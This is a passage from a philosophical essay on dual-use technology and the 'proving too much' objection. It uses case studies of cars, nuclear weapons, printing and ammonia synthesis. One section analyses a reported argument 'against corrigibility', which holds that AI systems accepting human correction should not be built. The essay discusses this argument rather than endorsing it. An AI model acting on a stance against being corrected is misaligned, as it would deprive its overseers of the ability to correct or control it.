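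He replies that a scientist who relies on intuition has the same biases, and that writing down the numbers makes them easier to notice. If people generally underestimate the chance of disaster, for instance, scientists can deliberately give the worst outcomes more weight. He also suggests that committees of scientific, health and security experts could do the weighing, while individual scientists followed the regulations. This is probably better than leaving it to the builder, though regulators have biases too. The public is more likely to blame regulators for a drug that kills a hundred people than for delaying one that would have saved a thousand. The European rule on image generators partly has the same problem, because it measures safeguards against the state of the art, which the companies largely create.

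Some scientists would rather not weigh the uses of their work. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) calls this "scientific isolationism", the view that people may make scientific decisions without morally judging how others are likely to use the knowledge. This view is easier to defend when a competent regulator judges the uses instead. Leo Szilard had no such regulator when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and no government official would have known what to ask him.

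Adding up lives can be unfair even with better judges, because it treats a project that benefits one group and endangers another as if everyone had agreed to it. If a drug would save 3,000 people in a rich country but its production would probably poison 2,000 villagers elsewhere, the total is favourable, but the villagers have a strong complaint. Douglas acknowledges that totals can miss how benefits and harms are distributed. Miller and Selgelid object that human rights might override future benefits. One answer is to use the calculation only to choose among projects that violate nobody's rights, though people then have to agree on which risks violate rights.

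### Whether knowledge can be divided

Changing a design works only if its good and bad uses can be at least partly separated. Nielsen argues that a deep understanding of nature often doesn't allow this. Quantum mechanics, the physics of very small things, helped produce semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. He doesn't think people could have had the benefits without the weapons. Few people today would want physicists to have left quantum mechanics alone if that meant giving up computers and modern medicine.

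He makes the point in an essay about superintelligent AI, which he thinks would be valuable largely because it could discover deep truths. Some useful truths would be very close to dangerous ones. A company could train its own system not to reveal the dangerous ones, but armies and others would want systems without that restriction. If he is right, safeguards on one product won't be enough, and people will have to control what others can do with the knowledge once they have it.

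In 1925 nobody could have separated the good uses of quantum mechanics from the bad ones, because nobody knew that computers or hydrogen bombs were coming. But making a bomb also took uranium, enrichment plants and detailed designs, which governments could guard without banning the physics. Miller and Selgelid note that discoveries useful for nuclear weapons have often had no direct benefit to people, whereas in biology the same discovery more often serves both medicine and weapons. This suggests that nuclear weapons are one of the easier cases for separating good uses from bad ones, provided that people do it at the stage of materials and designs rather than basic physics. A virus that almost any trained biologist could make from a published method would be a much harder case.

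## Whether the argument proves too much

The critic's objection is more than two thousand years old. In ancient Greece and Rome, opponents of rhetoric complained that clever speakers got criminals acquitted and talked cities into wars. The Roman teacher Quintilian, in *Institutio Oratoria* (1920 translation), replied that by this reasoning people should stop eating, since food often makes them ill, and no smith should forge a sword for a soldier, since a robber might use it. Aristotle had already written in *Rhetoric* that the same charge could be made against "all good things except virtue", and above all against the most useful ones, such as strength, health and wealth.

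Quintilian's sword is a better example than his food, because a man who falls ill after dinner hasn't misused anything. But both replies apply an opponent's reasoning to something else and reach a conclusion that nobody believes. This is often persuasive, though it can be hard to say exactly what it has refuted.

### Three readings of the objection

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, in *On Proving Too Much*, distinguishes three things that people might mean by the charge. One of his examples is Anselm's medieval argument for the existence of God:

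1. The word "God" means the greatest being that anyone could conceive of.
2. Existing is greater than not existing, so a God who didn't exist would fall short of that description.
3. Therefore God exists.

A monk called Gaunilo replied to Anselm's argument for God's existence by applying the same reasoning to a perfect island. By definition, no conceivable island is greater than the perfect one, and an island that exists is greater than one that doesn't, so the perfect island must exist. Since it obviously doesn't, something must be wrong with the reasoning in both arguments.

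Gaunilo might mean that one of Anselm's premises is false. Suppose Anselm's argument is valid, so that true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. Gaunilo's argument has the same form, so it is also valid. But its conclusion is false, so it must have a false premise, and Mizrahi infers that Anselm's argument must have one too. Someone who accepts all the premises about God and the island, but doesn't believe the island exists, must instead conclude that the form of both arguments is invalid.

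The third, milder reading allows that the premises give the conclusion some support but denies that they prove it. Govier (1985), in *Logical Analogies*, discusses an argument of this kind about drugs. Norman Podhoretz had argued that marijuana leads to heroin because nearly all heroin addicts began by smoking marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all of them also began by drinking water. Podhoretz need not have thought that his conclusion followed with certainty, but Govier thinks the reply damages his argument anyway, because it casts doubt on inferring a cause from that sort of correlation.

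Mizrahi's first reading works only if the critic also shows that the two arguments share a false premise, or at least that their corresponding premises are either both true or both false. For example, the argument "All mammals have lungs, trout are mammals, so trout have lungs" has a false conclusion, but this doesn't count against the same argument about whales, because the false premise is the one about trout. Anselm's defenders can likewise deny that the premises about the island and God must both be true or both be false. They can say that no island could be the greatest conceivable one, since another palm tree would always improve it, and that nothing similar is true of God.

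### The argument about the car

The exchange about cars took place under *against corrigibility*, a LessWrong post whose first argument was that particular people would end up commanding any AI that accepts correction. With the broad rule as a premise, that argument and the one about cars look like this:

| Line | Controllable AI | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI does what its controllers want. | The car does what its controllers want. |
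| 2 | Other people, who have ends of their own, could control the AI. | Other people, who have ends of their own, could control the car. |
| 3 | Nobody should build anything that other people could control for their own ends. | Nobody should build anything that other people could control for their own ends. |
| 4 | Therefore nobody should build the AI. | Therefore nobody should build the car. |

On the first reading, the critic's objection succeeds. Both arguments are valid, and lines 1 and 2 are true of cars, since a car goes wherever its driver steers it and the driver may be a thief. If line 4 is false of cars, line 3 must be false. Line 3 is the same in both columns, so the argument about AI also has a false premise.

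The Slate Star Codex blog post *Proving Too Much* praises this charge for disposing of complicated arguments in seconds, and one of the post's readers adds that it shows an argument has a flaw without showing where. Here, unusually, the critic can locate the flaw, because only one premise could be false.

But this depends on who the controllers are. The critic originally said that a car does what its *designer* wants, and the designer of an ordinary car can't send it anywhere after the sale. If "controllers" meant designers, line 1 would be false of most cars. The argument about cars would then fail for its own reason, as the argument about trout does, and line 3 might still be true. The critic would do better to count drivers, thieves and governments as controllers.

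Treating the argument as invalid adds little. People who argue this way rarely state line 3, and without it the conclusion doesn't follow, since lines 1 and 2 are true of cars and line 4 is false. But it is easy to repair the argument by adding a rule, and then the dispute is again about whether the rule is true.

If the charge is only that the support is inconclusive, the defender can agree. There may be some reason not to build anything that other people could control, even a car. The owner of a car factory in an unstable country has reason to worry that rebels will seize his trucks, but he may have better reasons to build them. His case shows that other considerations can outweigh the worry about control, but it doesn't show that they always do. The defender can add that the worry matters much more when the people in control could do very great harm.

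### Accepting the conclusion

A defender of the broad rule could accept that nobody should build cars. Mizrahi quotes an 1857 logic book in which J. W. Gilbart describes proving too much as proving points "that neither of the disputants admit to be true". If one of them does admit the further point, the charge has no force against that person. For example, one Slate Star Codex reader took it for granted that the choice poor women faced between prostitution and starvation was no argument against personal property. A communist replied that communists had been making that argument for a couple of centuries.

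Similarly, someone who thinks road deaths make cars a mistake won't mind a rule that forbids cars. But the broad rule also forbids blankets, which an army could requisition for a winter campaign, and hospitals, which a hostile government could take over. A person who accepted all this would be consistent, but would have to give up nearly everything people make to keep one rule.

The charge that the argument proves too much is therefore only as strong as its example. Both sides must be more confident in the verdict on that example than in the rule. Cars are a fairly good example, and blankets would be a better one.

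### Denying that the cases are parallel

The defender could instead argue that cars and AI are too different to compare, but most of the differences don't matter. As Govier explains, someone who refutes an argument by analogy keeps its essential features and varies the rest, and it takes judgement to tell which features are essential. One of her examples comes from Penelope Leach, a British writer on child care. Some people had defended nurseries for very young children on the ground that toddlers adapt to them. Leach replied that a girl of thirteen who has to run a household after her mother's death will adapt too, and nobody thinks that this makes it good for her. The difference in age is irrelevant, because the original argument relied only on the fact that children adapt.

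A difference between two cases breaks the parallel if it makes a premise false in the second case. A Slate Star Codex post gives the example of someone arguing that people can't be atheists because nobody can disprove God's existence. The post answers that, by the same reasoning, they can't disbelieve in Bigfoot either. A reader objected that claims about Bigfoot can be tested, for example by examining alleged hair samples and footprints. If such tests could disprove Bigfoot's existence, the premise is false for Bigfoot and the comparison fails.

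Other differences help only if the defender changes the argument. Suppose someone says that slavery is wrong because some masters beat their slaves, and an opponent replies that marriage must then be wrong too, because some husbands beat their wives. One of the blog's readers answered that a wife can leave and a slave can't. This is a good reason to condemn slavery and not marriage, but the original argument didn't mention leaving, so anyone who gives this answer has replaced a bad argument with a better one.

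The most important difference between cars and powerful AI is that powerful AI might enable its controllers to do far more harm than any driver could. But harm doesn't appear in line 3, so the defender can use this difference only by rewriting line 3 to restrict the principle.

### Restricting the principle

The defender replaces the broad rule with the narrow one, and so rejects the conclusion about cars. The reply still sounds like acceptance, since the defender begins by agreeing that the argument is "fully general" and adds that this is a good thing, because "such things should fully generally not be built".

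The defender is right that generality is not a fault in itself. A law against drunk driving applies to every driver, and nobody objects to it for that reason. Govier points out that if arguments didn't depend on general connections, the failure of a parallel argument would show nothing about the original. The broad rule is bad because some of its results are absurd. It also can't help anyone decide what to build, since it treats a bread knife the same as a nerve gas. The narrow rule is general too, but it distinguishes between them.

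However, restricting a principle can be a way of cheating. A defender could also escape the objection by saying that nobody should build anything other people could control unless it has a steering wheel, but the only reason to add that exception is to permit cars. The restriction to very great harm is suspicious for the same reason if defenders added it only after somebody mentioned cars.

The post's argument didn't prove too much. It had already said that it would be disastrous if an army or a government could "remake reality in their image", and nobody can do that with a car. The critic seems to have attacked a looser argument than the post made. A reader of Slate Star Codex complained that the charge of proving too much often feels like an attempt to embarrass opponents for careless wording instead of trying to understand them.

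But the defender still doesn't say what counts as "really bad", or why the rule should begin there. A good answer would persuade someone who had never heard of cars. It might be that some harm is irreversible. People mostly learn to live with dangerous things by making mistakes and correcting them, and they can't do this if the first mistake ruins them.

The defender must mean harm from which a whole society could not recover, because irreversibility in the ordinary sense is too common. Every death is irreversible, including deaths on the road, and many harmless artifacts are hard to get rid of. Miller mentions a Commodore Amiga computer, programmed by a high-school student in the 1980s, that was still controlling the air conditioning at nineteen schools in Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 2015. Replacing it would have cost at least $1.5 million. But even the narrower definition has a problem,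 since Hiroshima is a large and prosperous city today. A rule based strictly on irreversibility would forbid building enough nuclear bombs to end civilisation but might permit building one, which the defender certainly doesn't want.

Another candidate is the lack of any defence. People can tolerate dangerous things partly because somebody can usually step in before they do great damage. Police can chase a reckless driver, and a town can put bollards in front of a market. If nobody could step in, deciding not to build something may be the last good chance to prevent the harm. This reason applies to a single atomic bomb, because a city has little protection once one is on its way. The lack of a defence isn't enough alone, since a poison without an antidote might kill only one person at a time.

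The two reasons are more convincing when combined with the size of the harm. A builder has special reason to refuse when a thing could harm a great many people, nobody could stop it in time, and nobody could repair the damage afterwards. A thing with two of these features might also be too dangerous to build. These reasons don't depend on cars, so the restriction is probably principled, although the defender hasn't supplied the principle.

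If, as Aristotle remarked, the most useful things are also the ones people can do the most harm with, a rule against the most harmful things will sometimes forbid some of the most useful ones.

The restriction also leaves out some clear cases. A shopkeeper shouldn't sell a knife to a customer who shouts that he is about to kill his brother, although the knife will probably kill only one person. The near-certainty of misuse seems to make up for the smaller harm. This favours the version of the view in which the required chance of misuse falls as the possible harm rises, rather than the one that ignores any harm below a fixed threshold.

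### Drawing a line on a continuous scale

The harm a thing could do varies continuously, from a knife that might kill one person to a bomb that might kill a hundred thousand. A critic could argue that one more possible death never makes a permissible thing forbidden. If so, one could go from the knife to the bomb by small steps, and the bomb would be permissible too.

This argument itself proves too much. No single day turns a child into an adult, so by the same reasoning a newborn would be an adult. The law sensibly picks a birthday as the start of adulthood, even though a person is no more mature on that day than the day before. The defender could likewise choose a somewhat arbitrary line without accepting that knives and bombs are morally alike.

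A more serious problem is that the defender's two examples are very weak evidence for any particular line. A line at one thousand deaths would permit cars and forbid nuclear weapons, but so would a line at fifty thousand. The defender is also free to move the line whenever a new case gives an unwelcome result, and then the restriction really would be made to fit.

A fairer test is to fix the line first and then try it on something new. Suppose the defender sets it at ten thousand deaths. Destroying a dam above a large city could drown more people than that, so the narrow rule forbids building the dam if the builders expect people they don't trust to take it over. The rule still allows most dams, because their builders can expect that the people in charge won't want to drown the city, where many of them will live. It forbids a dam if the builders expect an invading army to hold the valley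 within a few years, which is quite reasonable. The condition about trust gives sensible results in both cases without moving the line.

### The charge against the neutral view

People who answer worries about misuse by saying "it is only a tool" face the same charge. Their argument can justify building a hammer, but it works just as well for a furnace in a Nazi death camp:

1. Tools contain no values, so only their uses can be good or bad.
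2. It is permissible to build anything that contains no values.
3. A death-camp furnace is a tool.
4. Therefore it is permissible to build a death-camp furnace.

Miller makes a similar argument with an example from the television series *Torchwood: Miracle Day*, in which people everywhere stop dying. Officials who had secretly planned for this have furnaces ready to burn people they think unworthy of living, such as the extremely ill. Miller argues that if the value-neutrality thesis is true, it was permissible to build the furnaces in advance, because only their use could be wrong.

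The conclusion is plainly false, and line 3 is hard to deny, so the fault must be in line 1 or line 2. Miller rejects line 1, the value-neutrality thesis. But lines 1 and 2 would both appear in the argument about the hammer, and showing that the argument proves too much doesn't show which of them is false. Someone who thinks that furnaces contain no values can keep line 1 and reject line 2, because a decision to build something can be wrong even if there is nothing wrong with the thing itself. The furnace example therefore refutes the step from neutrality to permission. To refute neutrality itself, Miller needs his other arguments, such as the one from the furnaces' design.

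Defenders of the neutral view can give the same three answers as the opponents of controllable AI. They could accept that building the furnaces was permissible, but hardly anyone would agree. They could deny that a furnace for murder victims is like a hammer, but they can't say that the furnace is a worse thing, since they think tools have no values. They can only say that people are much more likely to do something terrible with it. So they would have to restrict line 2, perhaps to say that building a tool is permissible unless its builder expects people to do very great harm with it. The narrow rule also forbids many of the things this would forbid.

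## Cars, nuclear weapons and movable type compared

The defender of the narrow rule treats cars and nuclear weapons as easy cases but gives almost no facts about either. A fair comparison requires asking the same questions about every case: how much harm one user could do, how much all users do together, who ended up in control, and how much of this the builder could have foreseen. Weighing harms against benefits also requires knowing what good the thing does and how people can defend themselves against its harms.

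### Cars

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the WHO press release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). WHO's previous global report gave a figure of 1.19 million a year, which PAHO's *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue* (2023) repeated. The death rate has fallen by 21 per cent since 2011. The number of deaths fell by only 9 per cent, according to iRAP's *WHO new data*, because the world's population grew. Crashes are still the leading cause of death among people aged 5 to 29.

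No single driver has killed anywhere near these totals. The deadliest known vehicle attack was in Nice on 14 July 2016, when a man drove a rented 19-tonne lorry through a holiday crowd and killed 86 people. Attacks with ordinary cars have killed fewer. In Zhuhai, southern China, a man drove a car into people exercising at a sports centre in November 2024 and killed 35.

So the defender is right that a single driver can't do anything really bad with a car, but drivers as a whole can. By one of the higher estimates, the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed about 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Road crashes worldwide now kill that many in less than ten weeks.

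The defender can reply that most road deaths do not result from misuse, and can count only the harm one driver could do. Even if makers could sell cars only to people they trusted, a great many of these deaths would still happen.

Those deaths still count when people weigh the harms of cars against their benefits. The benefits are large, since motor vehicles take patients to hospital, food to shops and people to jobs they could not reach on foot. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) puts the cost of crashes at 3 per cent of GDP in most countries, and a country that gave up motor vehicles would very likely lose more than that.

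The people who bear the risk are often not the ones who benefit most. More than half of those who die on the roads are walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle. According to the same fact sheet, low- and middle-income countries have around 60 per cent of the world's vehicles and 92 per cent of its road deaths. Rich countries have the other 40 per cent or so of vehicles and 8 per cent of deaths, so poorer countries have nearly eight times as many deaths per vehicle.

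Road death rates are higher in poorer countries partly because more people there ride motorcycles, but roads, speed limits, hospitals and vehicles probably explain much of the remaining difference. *Rich countries have cut road deaths by more than 30%* (Stobbe, 2026) reports that the reduction took 30 years. WHO found that road deaths fell by 36 per cent in its European region in the decade to 2021 and rose by 17 per cent in its African region, though the population there grew faster than that. A fall as large as Europe's suggests that much of the harm comes from how people build and use cars and roads, and that they can reduce it without giving up cars.

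Car makers did not always accept that they had a duty to protect people in crashes. Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision pushed the steering column back into his head. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), he blamed the car's design for his injury but not for the crash. General Motors argued that collisions were not an intended use of its cars. A federal appeals court ruled that collisions are foreseeable even though they are not intended, so manufacturers must take reasonable care to protect people in them, but need not build a crash-proof car.

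Regulators have since tried to influence the driver as well. Every new car sold in the European Union since July 2024 must have a system that detects the speed limit and warns the driver or eases off the accelerator. Drivers can override it or turn it off, so it would do little to stop someone who intends to kill. But a similar device, automatic brakes designed to help inattentive drivers, may have limited one attack. In December 2016 a man drove a hijacked lorry into a Christmas market in Berlin and killed about a dozen people. Investigators reportedly concluded that the brakes had stopped the lorry after 70 or 80 metres, whereas the lorry in Nice had gone on for nearly two kilometres.

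The claim that one person can't do very great harm with a car also assumes that each car has its own driver. In 2015 two security researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a motorway, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Somebody who could send the same command to a million moving cars might kill far more than 86 people. The narrow rule could then forbid connecting cars to a network that makes this possible, even though it permits the cars.

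The first car makers could not have foreseen most of this. In 1896 a car moving at little more than walking pace killed Bridget Driscoll at the Crystal Palace in London. The coroner reportedly said he hoped such a thing would never happen again. Although he knew that cars could kill people, he could not foresee that there would one day be more than a billion of them.

### Nuclear weapons

The bomb dropped on Hiroshima had killed an estimated 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of 1945, so a nuclear weapon clearly meets the narrow rule's condition about harm. It is less clear what the builders of the first nuclear weapons should have concluded about control, because most of them trusted the governments they worked for.

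Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had persuaded himself that the only way to stop Germany from using an atomic bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005) quotes his memoir, in which he wrote that he never imagined his own side would use the bomb, even against the Germans. Early in 1944 he joined the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where scientists were designing the bomb.

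In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat describes a dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt that this purpose betrayed an ally, as thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

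Other scientists had also joined because of Germany, and Rotblat wondered why they stayed. They most often said they were curious whether their calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others were afraid of damaging their careers. But he thought most scientists had no scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

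Rotblat's departure was probably less simple than he made it sound. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown that the British partly pushed him out. French scientists on the project wanted to go home and see their former chief, a known communist, which alarmed Groves. The British could reassure Groves by removing everyone on their team who wasn't British, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. For some years after the war, Rotblat taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme. He had also stayed on the project for about nine months after the dinner, so the news about Germany probably influenced him more than Groves's remark did.

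Even so, Rotblat's case reveals a gap in the narrow rule. The American government controlled the project throughout his time there, so the expected holder had not changed. He had trusted that government to deter Hitler, which is different from trusting it with a bomb after Hitler's defeat. A builder therefore has to consider both who will hold the thing and what they will want to do with it when it is ready. The people in charge can also change quickly. Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945, and the decision to use the bomb fell to Harry Truman, who had known almost nothing about it as vice-president.

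That June, seven scientists at the project's laboratory in Chicago tried to influence the decision. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) warned that the United States could not keep the weapon to itself, because physicists elsewhere already understood the basic facts. America also could not count on controlling all the uranium, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and probably had some. The scientists estimated that other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight to ten. Having more bombs would not make America safe, because an enemy who feared being outgunned might strike first.

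Szilard and the other six wanted representatives of the United Nations to watch the demonstration he favoured, in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that if America used the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would hardly trust its proposal to abolish such weapons. James Franck took the report to Washington for the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, but according to the Nuclear Museum, one of Stimson's aides misled Franck. *The Manhattan Project* recounts that the government's scientific advisers disagreed with it. A military censor changed the report's advice that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone".

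The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, with some help from spies. Franck and colleagues had been almost exactly right about the timing. They were less accurate about the end of the war. They doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's resistance, but Japan surrendered within a week of Nagasaki, though historians still dispute how much the bombs contributed. The builders could predict several years ahead who would get the weapon next, which is the question that matters most to the narrow rule, but they set out this prediction only weeks before the first bomb was ready.

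The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that the nine nuclear states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and 4,012 of these were deployed with missiles or aircraft, including more than 2,000 on high alert. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, find that the stockpiles had grown by roughly 130 warheads in a year. North Korea has perhaps 60 warheads. Someone who helped build the bomb in 1943 and trusted Roosevelt and Churchill with it was also unknowingly helping to develop a weapon that Stalin, Mao and Kim Jong Un would later acquire.

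#### The case for deterrence

The main argument that nuclear weapons have been worth building is Tallarita's, that they have probably helped to prevent another world war. The great powers fought two world wars in the thirty-one years before Hiroshima and have fought none in the eighty-one years since. Supporters also point out that Russia invaded Ukraine after Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, although Ukraine never had independent control of them.

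The 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, both nuclear states, could support either side of the debate over deterrence. In May, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says the conflict challenges the logic of deterrence, and it does show that nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack. But SIPRI also reports that both governments took steps to avoid escalation, as a supporter of deterrence would expect.

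The argument that nuclear weapons save lives by deterring war depends heavily on the annual chance of nuclear war, which nobody knows. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be one world war a century, killing 60 million people, about as many as the last one did. Deterrence would then save an average of 600,000 lives a year. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, the weapons save more lives than they take only if the chance of such a war is below 0.06 per cent a year (600,000 divided by a billion).

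We can't conclude from eighty years without a nuclear war that the chance is that low. If it were 0.6 per cent a year, ten times too high, the probability of avoiding one for eighty years would still be 0.994^80, or about 62 per cent. The future may also be more dangerous than the past. Matt Korda of SIPRI warns that as some nuclear states become more authoritarian, nobody can assume that their leaders will receive accurate information in a crisis or act rationally.

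There is also no good defence against nuclear weapons. The Franck Report considered dispersing American industry and the population of the big cities across the country, but admitted that this would be staggeringly difficult. The American government is now planning a missile shield called Golden Dome, estimated to cost $1.2 trillion, but few people expect it to stop every missile in a large attack.

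The narrow rule forbids building nuclear weapons for anyone who expects them to spread as they did. That seems right for a country at peace but is harder to accept for a physicist in 1942 who thought Hitler might get the bomb first, because the rule leaves out what may happen if she refuses.

### Movable type

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1450. Over the next fifty years the price of books fell by two-thirds. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, tried to measure how presses affected the cities that had them. Income records are too scarce, so he used population growth as a sign of prosperity, since people moved to cities that were doing well. He found that the 205 cities with presses by 1500 grew about 60 per cent faster between 1500 and 1600 than similar cities without one, although they had not been growing significantly faster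 before.

Printers might have chosen cities that were about to prosper, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of printing itself. Almost all the early printers were Germans who had learned the trade from Gutenberg, his partners or their apprentices, so cities near Mainz tended to get presses sooner. Before printing, these cities had grown no faster than distant ones. The method assumes that they grew faster afterwards only because they were more likely to have presses. By this estimate, a press added about 78 percentage points to a city's growth over the century, compared with about 20 in the simpler comparisons. Dittmar found no significant effect when he used distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead.

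The larger figure is very uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from close to zero to about twice the estimate. The benefit also went mostly to ports, while inland cities with presses gained little that Dittmar could distinguish from chance. This fits his explanation that printing taught people to trade. From the 1480s, printers produced many textbooks that showed future merchants how to calculate interest, exchange rates and shares of profit, and the first printed account of double-entry bookkeeping appeared in 1494. Dittmar and Seabold later found that cities grew more where printers produced more of this business material.

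#### Witch trials

Printers also spread much worse advice. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. People had believed in witches for centuries, but some theologians now taught that witches were conspiring with the devil against Christian society. In 1487 a Dominican friar, Heinrich Kramer, published *Malleus maleficarum*, a handbook explaining this theory and how magistrates should investigate and convict witches, using torture and hearsay if necessary. It had 28 editions at a time when most books had only one.

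Records from 553 cities in Central Europe suggest that the *Malleus* made witch trials somewhat more likely. About a quarter of these cities held a witch trial between 1400 and 1650. A city's odds of holding its first trial were about 30 per cent higher when printers had produced 2.8 editions of the book in the previous ten years than when they had produced the average of about 1.1. This estimate allows for nearby trials, religious battles, the weather, local government and each city's position in the trade network. Trials in neighbouring cities and good trade connections also made a first trial more likely.

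The evidence for the book's effect is weaker than Dittmar's evidence on merchants. Cities close to where the *Malleus* was printed were no more likely to start trials than those further away, although the book presumably reached them first. The number of recent editions was also the same for every city in a given year, so its link with trials might partly reflect something else happening in those years. Printers may have produced the book because people already wanted to hunt witches, though only five of the nine cities that printed it had any trials.

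Even if the book did encourage trials, printing it could not kill anyone directly. A magistrate had to read or hear of the book, believe it, arrest a suspect and pass sentence. Critics could also print their objections. The physician Johann Weyer published a long attack on witch-hunting in 1563, and the Jesuit Friedrich Spee published another in 1631, after hearing the confessions of condemned prisoners.

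#### The Reformation and its wars

Martin Luther became a best-selling author within a few years of publishing his criticisms of the Church in 1517. Using cities' distance from Mainz, *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2014) estimated that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. A draft of the paper (Rubin, 2012) put the difference at 52.1 points, so the estimate evidently depends a good deal on the method. Readers judged the effect a harm or a benefit depending on their religion.

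The wars that followed are easier to count as harm. Dittmar notes that the Thirty Years War (1618–1648) killed or drove away as much as 30 per cent of the population in parts of north-eastern Germany, and the output of German presses fell by about 80 per cent. He thinks the religious conflict that printing helped spread may have cancelled out some of printing's economic benefits. From 1500 to 1800, European cities with early presses grew by only about 7 percentage points more than the rest, and in Germany they grew more slowly.

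But Christians had fought over doctrine before they had printing. The Hussite wars devastated Bohemia between 1419 and 1434, and popes had been sending crusaders against heretics since the thirteenth century. Without printing there would probably have been fewer Protestants and perhaps a smaller war, but nobody can say how much smaller.

#### Attempts at control

Gutenberg was the first person to restrict printing, to protect his business. When one of his early partners died, he sent a servant to take apart a press in the man's house so that the heirs would not learn how it worked. Type was cast from a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and nobody published full instructions until 1540. The secrecy slowed printing down but could not confine it to Mainz, because every apprentice who left took the secret with him.

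According to Dittmar, anyone with the skill and money could set up a press before 1500 without permission from a guild or government. Rulers instead tried to control what people printed. In 1486 the Archbishop of Mainz required approval for books translated into German. Francis I of France banned all printing in January 1535, after Protestants had put up posters in Paris attacking the Mass, but he dropped the ban within weeks. The Pope issued a general list of forbidden books in 1559. England limited the number of printers and required books to be licensed for most of the period until 1695, yet thousands of unlicensed pamphlets appeared during its civil war in the 1640s.

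These controls stopped some books and ruined some printers, but they often failed against writers who could move to another city. Censors could also misuse them. A government with the power to suppress the *Malleus* could also have suppressed Spee's reply to it. In the 1480s, the *Malleus* had the better chance of approval because Kramer could print a papal bull against witches at the front.

#### The rule in 1450

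Suppose Gutenberg had applied the narrow rule. He should certainly have expected people he didn't trust to get presses, since his secret offered little protection. Whether he should also have expected very great harm depends on how directly the harm has to follow. If the rule covers only what a holder could do with the resources likely to be available, it would have allowed printing, because a printer with a few hundred pounds of metal type could not have killed thousands of people. If it also covers harm that readers choose to do afterwards, Gutenberg could have imagined a printed call to a crusade or a massacre, because people already copied such calls by hand.

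His idea of great harm might also have been different from a modern reader's. Many devout people in 1450 thought heresy led souls to eternal punishment, which they considered worse than any war. A builder who believed this, and expected heretics to get presses, would have had an excellent reason under the narrow rule to destroy his type. Doing so would also have deprived Europe of cheap schoolbooks, Bibles and medical texts. He would have applied the rule as its defender intends, and most people today would think the result a disaster.

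The defender can fairly answthat a rule should not be judged by its results for someone with false beliefs, because a false belief can spoil almost any rule. But a builder can only apply the rule with the beliefs he has, and it gives him no reason to hesitate before giving up enormous benefits. If Gutenberg had at least listed what printing might do for merchants, doctors and the poor, he might have been slower to act on his fear of heresy.

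### Ammonia

Printing might seem to escape the narrow rule because books kill only through other people's decisions. The synthesis of ammonia is harder to excuse. Plants need nitrogen, and although most of the air consists of it, they can't use it in that form. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed the company BASF how to combine it with hydrogen under high pressure, using a catalyst, to make ammonia:

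N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Carl Bosch turned this into an industrial process, and BASF opened the first factory in 1913. Farmers use the ammonia as fertiliser, either directly or after factories convert it into other compounds. By common estimates, it now helps grow the food of nearly half the world's population, about four billion people.

Chemists can also turn ammonia into nitric acid, which they use to make explosives. Before the First World War, Germany imported most of its nitrates from Chile, and the British navy cut off the supply in 1914. Many historians think Germany would have run short of ammunition within a year or two without nitrates made from synthetic ammonia. Germany had another method of extracting nitrogen from the air, so Haber's process was not the only reason it could go on fighting. But if the process prolonged the war by even one year, well over a million more people died as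 a result.

Individuals can do much less harm with ammonium nitrate than states can. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh filled a rented lorry with about two tonnes of ammonium nitrate fertiliser and fuel, and killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Governments can partly guard against such attacks. The European Union, for example, restricts public sales of concentrated ammonium nitrate, though such rules don't stop a state that owns the factory.

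Haber could have foreseen both uses, because people already used Chilean nitrates for fertiliser and gunpowder. The British chemist William Crookes had also warned in 1898 that the world would run out of wheat unless chemists found a way to use the nitrogen in the air. A chemist in 1909 who distrusted the German general staff, and thought a European war likely, would have had strong grounds under the narrow rule for abandoning the work. The rule would have restrained that more cautious chemist but permitted Haber to continue, because he trusted his government and later directed its use of poison gas.

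The defender would do better to abandon the claim that benefits never matter. It is hard to believe that anyone should have given up ammonia synthesis, which would help feed billions of people, because one government might use it to fight a longer war, especially as governments could also try to prevent that war. The defender's suggestion that builders should refuse only to remove the *last* serious obstacle to great harm doesn't help much, because a shortage of nitrates was one of the few serious obstacles to a long German war in 1914, and ammonia synthesis helped to remove it.

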